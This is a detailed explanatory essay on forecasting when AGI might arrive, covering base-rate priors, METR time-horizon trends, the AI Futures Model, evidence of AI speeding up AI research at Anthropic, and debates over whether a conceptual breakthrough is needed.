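Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. Davidson counted two in the past ten thousand years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He assumed that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing faster, so his estimate for 1957 is much higher than two in ten thousand. His shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* puts the chance of such a change that year between 1/130 and 1/40. That is an upper limit for f, because AGI is only one of the transformative technologies that could arrive.

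Scientists were working on other ambitious technologies in 2020, and these also limit how high f can be. If f were much above 1/100, similar reasoning about all of them would lead us to expect more breakthroughs than the world usually sees.

Davidson had his best data on mathematical conjectures, the reference class he trusted least. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) took notable conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them. The number still open fell by half about every 117 years, which means each open conjecture had a yearly chance of resolution of 1 − 0.5^(1/117), or about 1/170. The list may be skewed, since some conjectures are famous because they were hard and others because somebody solved them. Davidson also doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The rate is also out of date, since AI is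 now settling problems such as the Jacobian conjecture, as Fortune (2026) reported.

He therefore favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He called the supporting arguments "fairly weak" and thought other people could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Across his range, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 varies about sixfold.

### Counting effort instead of years

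Far more people work on AI now than in the 1960s, so calendar years are a crude measure of effort. Davidson therefore also counted trials by growth in the total AI research done so far. He treated equal percentage increases as equally likely to produce AGI, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years counts as much as going from 100 to 200. This allows for diminishing returns, since each trial takes more work than the last.

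The number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so Davidson counted one trial a year for a field growing at that rate. Judging by the number of published papers, AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so it gets roughly 2.6 trials a year. That makes about 164 failed trials in the 64 years to the end of 2020 and about 41 more trials in the 16 years to 2036. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 41/(300 + 164 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% when each calendar year counts as one trial.

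Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances. Under Laplace's rule the two effects cancel, so the result stays at 20%. When f is low, the past failures matter much less, so the extra future chances raise the result. If research keeps growing at 11%, the same adjustment raises the 1.3% for 2027–2031 to about 2.6%.

Davidson applied the same idea to the computing power used to develop the largest AI system to date. To convert between research and computing power, he used an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled. So he treated a 1% increase in research as equivalent to about a 5% increase in computing power. Even at that conversion rate, the years to 2036 would contain many trials,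 because falling prices and rising budgets were increasing computing power so fast. He averaged the results with estimates based on how much computation a human brain does in thirty years and how much evolution needed to produce the brain.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
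| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the ways of counting by giving each a starting weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that implied a high probability of AGI by 2020. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs produced chances from 1% to 18%.

That was a figure for early 2021, and it has fallen since. Davidson calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, the chance by 2036 would drop to 4.6%. Spread evenly over the eleven years from 2026, that is about 2% for any five of them. Survey respondents and market traders meanwhile moved towards earlier dates because they could see what AI had learned to do, while Davidson's method used only the fact that AGI had not arrived.

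### Can research be a series of trials?

One objection is that the early failures are weak evidence about the chances today, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957, just as nobody could have flown to the moon in 1900. Davidson's first reply is to start the count later, for example in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. With only 26 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 16% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, while f = 1/300 gives 1.5%. The starting date therefore makes a large difference for someone who thought AGI would be easy, but very little for someone who expected it to take centuries.

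A related objection is that when each calendar year counts as a trial, every year without AGI lowers the estimated chance for the next year, whereas many forecasters think the chance is rising. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several steps, so the annual chance starts near zero and climbs before it falls. After about fifty years, their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, but only because the models included no information about how many steps were left. A forecaster with good evidence that only one step remains, or ten, should not expect the same agreement.

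Davidson deliberately excluded evidence of AI's progress, and this is the method's most serious limitation. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the resources going into AI research and on whether AGI had arrived. That person would give the same odds whether today's best AI could barely recognise a cat or could do most office work. Davidson wrote that the method is not useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, or when clear warning signs would precede success. In 2021 he expected the excluded evidence to lower the odds for the next few years, because AI was still far from being able to do scientific research or run a company. AI has since improved so much that many forecasters now think this evidence raises the odds.

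The method also distinguishes poorly between kinds of AGI. A superhuman AI researcher should be easier to build than a system that beats top experts at everything. But both belong to much the same reference classes, and we can't tell from those classes how far apart the two values of f should be.

### A starting point for stronger evidence

The base rate is still useful as a prior, the probability a forecaster starts with before considering other evidence, because it shows how strong that evidence has to be. A prior of 5/374 means odds of 5 to 369 in favour of AGI by the end of 2031. To reach an even chance, the forecaster needs evidence about 74 times as likely to appear if AGI is less than five years away as otherwise. Starting from Laplace's 6.6%, the evidence only has to be 14 times as likely.

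Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI as capable as today's was certain to exist by now if AGI is coming within five years, but had only a 1 in 20 chance of existing by now if it is not. This evidence multiplies the odds of AGI within five years by 20, which raises a prior of 1.3% to 21% and a prior of 6.6% to 58%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still give very different probabilities, because in 1956 one would have expected AGI to take centuries and the other would not.

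## How are odds drawn from measured trends in AI?

Trend-based forecasts start from what AI can already do, which Davidson's base rate deliberately ignored. The forecaster picks a measure that rises as AI improves, works out how fast it is rising, decides what level would amount to AGI, and calculates when the trend will reach that level.

Early forecasts of this kind compared computing power with the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the power of computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 1988 he expected AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a brain.

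Cotra also allowed for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, a company can do twice as much with its existing chips. Multiplying physical computing power by these gains gives "effective compute", which later models also use. Cotra estimated how fast effective compute would grow and how much of it AGI might need, and these estimates gave a median date of 2050. The forecast was close on spending and on the price of computing power, but Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and later estimates were nearer 200%. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at the first rate and about two at the second.

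Comparisons with the brain were the best available basis for forecasts when AI could do little that an employer would pay for. Forecasters can now measure the length of the jobs AI completes.

### Measuring AI in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the most widely used of these measures in March 2025. It timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

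For example, an AI might succeed on 90% of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, 50% of those that take four hours and 10% of those that take 96 hours. Its time horizon is four hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The AI itself may finish a four-hour task in a few minutes, but it fails half of them, so nobody can rely on it for half a day's work.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year instead of a little over threefold.

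### How long a task is long enough?

If the horizon keeps doubling every d months, it will grow from 27 hours to a target of H hours in d × log₂(H/27) months. A full-time job comes to about 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times the present horizon, or 6.2 doublings. A project of 200,000 hours would take a hundred people a year.

| Required horizon | Doublings still to go | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
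|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one person for a month) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours (one person for a year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 200,000 hours (a hundred people for a year) | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

Counting from November 2026, the dates run from summer 2027 to spring 2034. The measurements can help a forecaster choose between the two paces in the last two columns, but not between the thresholds in the rows. A forecaster might favour a short threshold because people rarely work for a year without dividing the job into pieces, so an AI that can handle each piece and plan the next one might manage the whole job. Others might favour a very long threshold because 50% success isn't good enough for most work and real jobs are messier than test tasks. Moving from the 2,000-hour threshold to the 200,000-hour one adds two years at the faster pace and almost four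 at the slower.

A forecaster can turn the table into a probability by deciding how likely each threshold and each pace is. Anna might think that 2,000 and 200,000 hours are equally likely to be the right threshold, and that the two paces are equally likely. Three of the four combinations reach the threshold within 60 months, so she gets 75% within five years. If she also sees a 30% chance that no horizon on software tasks would amount to AGI, her figure drops to about 53%. Ben accepts the same METR measurements and has the same 30% doubt, but he puts 80% on the higher threshold and 80% on the slower pace. The combination that misses the deadline then has a probability of 64%, so his five-year figure is 0.36 × 0.7, or about 25%.

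### Errors in the horizon

The starting point of 27 hours is uncertain. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Almost none of the tasks were hard enough to test the model, so METR added longer ones in November.

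Errors of this kind affect the doubling time less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could all be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the dates in the table by four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower, much less than a change of threshold does. The doubling time could still be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, because it would then have understated how long those tasks are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

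The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder for an AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed this range some time ago, and beyond it the relationship between length and difficulty is close to the straight line that METR assumed. Nobody has enough data to say whether it stays straight between 27 and 2,000 hours.

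*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. On this view, whether AI is improving "exponentially" depends on the choice of scale, which is a good reason not to read much into the shape of a curve. Forecasting a date requires only that the trend continues and that the threshold at its end is meaningful, but the forecast then depends even more on the threshold.

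The pace could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens what worked. Companies could quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, that spending can grow only as fast as the total budget. The post therefore predicted that slower progress would return in 2026 or 2027, though its median forecast for AGI was still only three years away. It put growth at tenfold a year, and METR's November figure is the same, so the slowdown has not appeared yet.

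### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built a more elaborate model because a straight line leaves out factors that could change the pace of progress. Progress would slow if companies couldn't keep increasing their computing power at the present rate, and it would speed up if AI took over part of AI research.

The original version begins with METR's trend. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an AI would need to be an "automated coder", able to replace a company's entire coding staff. The model converts that time horizon into the effective compute required and projects when a leading company will have that much. Growth in effective compute depends on the number of chips, the amount of human and AI labour, and how hard new ideas are to find.

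Automating coding speeds up research only so far, because researchers still have to run experiments and a company has a limited number of chips to run them on. The model therefore includes "research taste", the skill of choosing a direction, picking the most informative experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same chips. In the model, an AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) when its taste matches that of the best human researcher. The group describes its modeling of the step from SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as very rough.

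Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. If a milestone would take four years at today's pace, but the pace rises by half after each quarter of the distance, the four quarters take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, or about two years and five months in total. In the model, each round of improvement speeds up research, but new ideas also become harder to find. In some runs, the acceleration takes AI from SAR to far beyond human ability within months. In others, it fades until more chips arrive.

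To get a probability, the forecaster gives each uncertain input a range instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the model, records the arrival date, and repeats this many times. If SAR arrives by the end of 2031 in 60% of the runs, the model's probability for that date is 60%. This figure reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs. The group says that data supports only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

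The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025, Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unnoticed mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo's own intuition was for earlier dates than the model's, but he mostly deferred to it.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The model allows time horizons to grow "superexponentially", so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, and this input affects the result more than most. If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, n doublings take d × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. When r is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only d/(1 − r) months, which is 36 months if d = 3.6 and r = 0.9.

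| Change in each successive doubling time | Wait for 2,000 hours | Wait for 200,000 hours | Wait for an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 17 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| 5% shorter | 20 months | 35 months | 72 months |
| No change | 22 months | 46 months | Never |
| 10% longer | 29 months | 87 months | Never |

All of these projections start from a horizon of 27 hours and a first doubling time of 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, every threshold, however high, is reached within three years, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The starting horizon also matters much less. A 5% reduction is hard to distinguish from no change in a few years of noisy data.

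One version of the forecast behind *AI 2027* used the 10% reduction. In a critique published in June 2025, the blogger titotal objected that the team had little evidence for such a curve. titotal also objected that the curve largely determined the result in advance, and the arithmetic supports this objection.

The AI Futures Project defends its faster-than-exponential curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the measured time horizon must reach infinity at some finite date, which an ordinary exponential never does. If AI does get that far, the curve must bend upwards at some point, but not necessarily before AI can replace a coding staff, and a five-year forecast depends on that timing. The group let users of its model choose an exponential or slower curve instead. By August 2026 it listed the disagreement over the curve's shape among the "huge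 weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, alongside doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

### Coding speed and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

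Their simple version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would therefore arrive in May 2028.

This threshold is easier to defend than a number of hours, but the current uplift is hard to measure. METR's trial with software developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, raising the uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast for the automated coder from spring 2030 to September 2027.

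The other addition was revenue, on the reasoning that customers pay for work AI can really do. In a crude version of this estimate, the December 2025 post took the roughly $20 billion a year that leading AI companies were earning and projected it forward at its current growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. It would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports growth of 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. From the same starting point, revenue would reach $100 trillion in 2033 at the slowest of these rates and in early 2030 at the fastest. Every earlier technology boom levelled off long before it took over the economy, as the AI Futures Project concedes, and nobody knows what revenue would indicate AGI.

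All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The methods are only partly independent, however, because each combines a different requirement with the same model of how effective compute grows. The forecasters differed considerably, even though they all assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
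|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The biggest recent change in these forecasts came from an attempt to measure the feedback directly. From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked with internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave the team free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

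METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

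When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do, in which case the company's own trend is the better guide.

One unusually good model can raise the average rate of progress even if progress then continues at its old speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview could explain the data from public models. But the scores of the unreleased models METR saw keep rising after that jump, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

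For a forecast of AGI, the cause of faster AI progress matters as much as the speed. A company that buys chips faster for a year might not be able to repeat that, whereas acceleration from AI can lead to further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would make the pace 1.72 times the old one. This is close to the 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report in November.

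### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows through more chips and better software. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth. If the number of chips keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

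Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments. With the same chips, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at a labour speed-up of roughly tenfold, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one. Anthropic employees informally reported about twelvefold.

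Each step magnifies errors in the one before. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, an even split between chips and software gives a labour speed-up of 2.6 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the true pace is 3 times the old one, the speed-up is 25 times. The match with the employees' reports is only suggestive, because a range that wide would have matched almost any report.

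Forecast dates depend heavily on the size of the speed-up. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding uplift was 2. With an uplift of 10, the same formula would put an automated coder only one doubling, or about five months, away.

### From surprise to forecast

The finding surprised the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model, run with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. METR's report was the biggest influence on the group's November forecasts for SAR and TED-AI. The group arrived at its 2027 date for SAR in several ways.

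| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in staff-reported labour speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

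In the last method, the team kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, then checked when SAR arrives in them. In these futures, AI tends to have good research taste already, typically equal to a median human researcher's. When the team also required a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the two conditions together imply slower growth than in most of the runs that match November alone.

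This is a sound way to learn from evidence if the evidence is reliable. But the runs that survive had a very low probability in the model, and they may be the ones with the strangest assumptions. The filter also treats 1.7 as certain. To reach an even chance, a forecaster who started at 4% and allowed for error in METR's estimate would need evidence 24 times as likely to appear with such an acceleration as without it. The internal data METR had access to might be that strong, but the public evidence, which includes estimates as low as 1.1 and 1.4, probably isn't.

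A third possibility is that the model's original probability was too low. The team takes this seriously and has looked for faulty assumptions, but has reached no strong conclusions. Its expectations were not unusual. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows these trends closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warn that there may be modelling errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main result.

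The methods in the table support one another less than five independent studies would, because most rely on Anthropic's own figures, METR's reading of those figures, or both.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company wanted to withhold details that could help its competitors. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. The removed material included METR's grounds for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't test the 80% figure that produced the 1.7.

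Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could print. That fits METR's statement that the hidden evidence informed its conclusions most. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, so seeing all of it might not have settled the question. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was also tentative, finding it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

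Employees' public estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence of a different kind. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited previous research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a real fourfold speed-up of all labour very unlikely at the time.

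The forecasters reply that a constant bias matters less than it seems. If employees always overstate the uplift's excess over 1 by the same factor, the doubling time of that excess is still correct. Reported coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this to around 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo used five. This answers the objection about the growth rate, as long as employees' enthusiasm hasn't grown as the tools improved, but it doesn't correct the estimate of today's uplift, which the formula also needs.

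Counting output avoids relying on opinions but raises the question of what to count. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from standard economic models that if each line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

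### Real research is messier than test tasks

Other companies' data suggest a much lower starting point. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at an 80% success rate, using benchmark-based estimates and figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available in September 2026, benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours of human work, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

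A 33-fold gap is five doublings. If the gap stays constant, real work will reach any given threshold about 18 months after the benchmarks do at the faster pace, or three years after at the slower one. Naam finds the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies, but it hasn't published comparable data.

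Horizons at 80% depend heavily on which tasks people set, though. Researchers sometimes give an AI a task that nobody could complete. If a fifth of the tasks at every length are like that, even a perfect AI could not score above 80%. This objection, which Naam discusses, makes the 12-minute figure a doubtful measure of ability. It matters less for the comparison between June and October, unless researchers began to set harder tasks as the models improved.

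The acceleration may be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models by reinforcement learning. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

METR's November tests included some tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, and they tested only public models, which are weaker than the ones companies use internally. But designing a useful evaluation takes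 the kind of judgement called research taste in the AI Futures Model. Public models already match or beat skilled people on most of METR's coding tasks. For a forecast of SAR in 2027 to come true, AI must also match the best human researchers at work like designing evaluations within thirteen months.

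## Does AGI need a conceptual breakthrough?

A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea about how to build AI that would not come from adding computing power or refining known methods. Forecasts based on trends assume that known methods can produce every ability AGI requires. If one of those abilities needs a breakthrough, test scores could keep rising for years while AI stayed short of AGI. Researchers disagree about whether AGI needs one, and those who think it does disagree about what is missing.

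### Enough, almost enough or the wrong approach

Some company leaders think known methods are enough to build AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to do so. A year later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that if the exponential trend continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, sets out the evidence for this view.

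Each year, companies use about four times as much computation to train their models, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows about twelvefold a year. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs. The biggest cause of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was that OpenAI applied much more computation to the same techniques. On current trends, companies could repeat that increase in computation by about 2028.

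Past sceptics have also been wrong about what these techniques could do. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within months GPT-3.5 could sometimes say correctly what would happen to the object, and GPT-4 did so easily. LeCun had chosen the example as something that text could not teach, although one easy question doesn't establish a general understanding of physics.

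The main worry about known methods is that they work best where a computer can check the answer. 80,000 Hours considers this the strongest argument against rapid progress, because AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but remain poor at long, vague ones that depend on a lot of context. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets only about 1.8 times as much work done, because the other half takes as long as before.

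A middle view is that today's models are the right foundation but one or a few ideas are still missing. Hassabis leans this way, as does Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that models generalise far worse than people, since they score very well on tests and then make basic mistakes in ordinary use. He expected more scale to improve models without closing this gap, and said the field needed to return to research.

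Other researchers think the present approach is wrong. They agree that language models won't become AGI, but each names a different missing idea.

LeCun wants AI to have a world model, which predicts what will happen if it takes a given action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training AI to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, rather than every detail. A driver needs to predict whether the car ahead will brake, but not how each leaf beside the road will move. The AI could then plan by trying out actions in its model before taking any.

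François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, thinks AI needs a more efficient way to acquire skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, a model that does well after practising on millions of similar problems has shown little intelligence. Chollet favours combining neural networks with program search, in which the network suggests candidate programs and the computer checks which ones fit the examples. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the claim that current models can't handle unfamiliar tasks, although the model did much worse with the standard software.

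In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the neuroscience company Numenta, proposed that the neocortex contains many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns models of objects. Each column tracks the position of a moving finger or eye relative to an object, and the columns then "vote" on what the object is. Hawkins thinks AI lacks models like these, which tie knowledge to location and movement.

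Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI should learn from the results of its own actions for as long as it runs. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Advocates of scaling often cite it, but Sutton regards learning from human text as another way of building in human knowledge, and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that learn from text.

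The four ideas overlap but call for different research. Hawkins's maps require something that moves, whereas Chollet's program search could happen entirely inside a computer. The critics' agreement that language models fall short therefore only weakly supports any one of the alternatives. It also doesn't mean that AGI is far away, since 80,000 Hours quotes LeCun as now expecting it in "several years". Companies have already moved partway towards Sutton's position by training agents with rewards for successful actions, though the agents stop learning when training ends.

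### What 475 people doubted

The figure that sceptics cite most often comes from *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, March 2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The report combined the work of a panel of experienced researchers with a survey of 475 people, 76% of whom thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

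News reports narrowed the question's phrase "current AI approaches", which could include reinforcement learning and robotics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models in its title, while TechSpot described the doubt as being about adding computing power and data to current models. TechSpot also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticising the vast investments in scaling without a comparable effort to understand how the systems work.

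The result doesn't mean that researchers saw a 24% chance that scaling would be enough. If the 76% each put the probability at 30% and everyone else put it at 70%, the average would be about 40%. With 10% and 60%, it would be 22%. The question also had no deadline and didn't cover how soon someone might find a new approach, so a respondent could doubt scaling and still expect AGI within five years.

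Two thirds of the respondents were academics, according to The Decoder, and only 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Academics may be less invested in the commercial success of scaling, but they also see less of what companies are developing. The report came out about six months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the respondents had seen little of what such models would achieve.

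### The abilities said to be missing

People who think today's AI lacks something important most often mention continual learning, long-term memory, world models and consistency. All four are matters of degree, and AI has improved much more at some than at others.

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring skills on the job. A new employee improves for months, but a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after its release. Amodei forecast that AI developers would satisfactorily address this in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, that looks wrong. In October, 80,000 Hours still listed the inability to keep updating parameters, or to learn from small amounts of data, among the biggest weaknesses of current systems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published in late November, Patel (2026) says models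 are still less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor.

Amodei could reply that "satisfactorily" doesn't require a model to update its parameters. A model can also learn within its context window, the text it can take into account at once, and 80,000 Hours thinks longer windows and more pretraining might be enough. A company might also have a solution it hasn't released, but neither possibility amounts to a public success.

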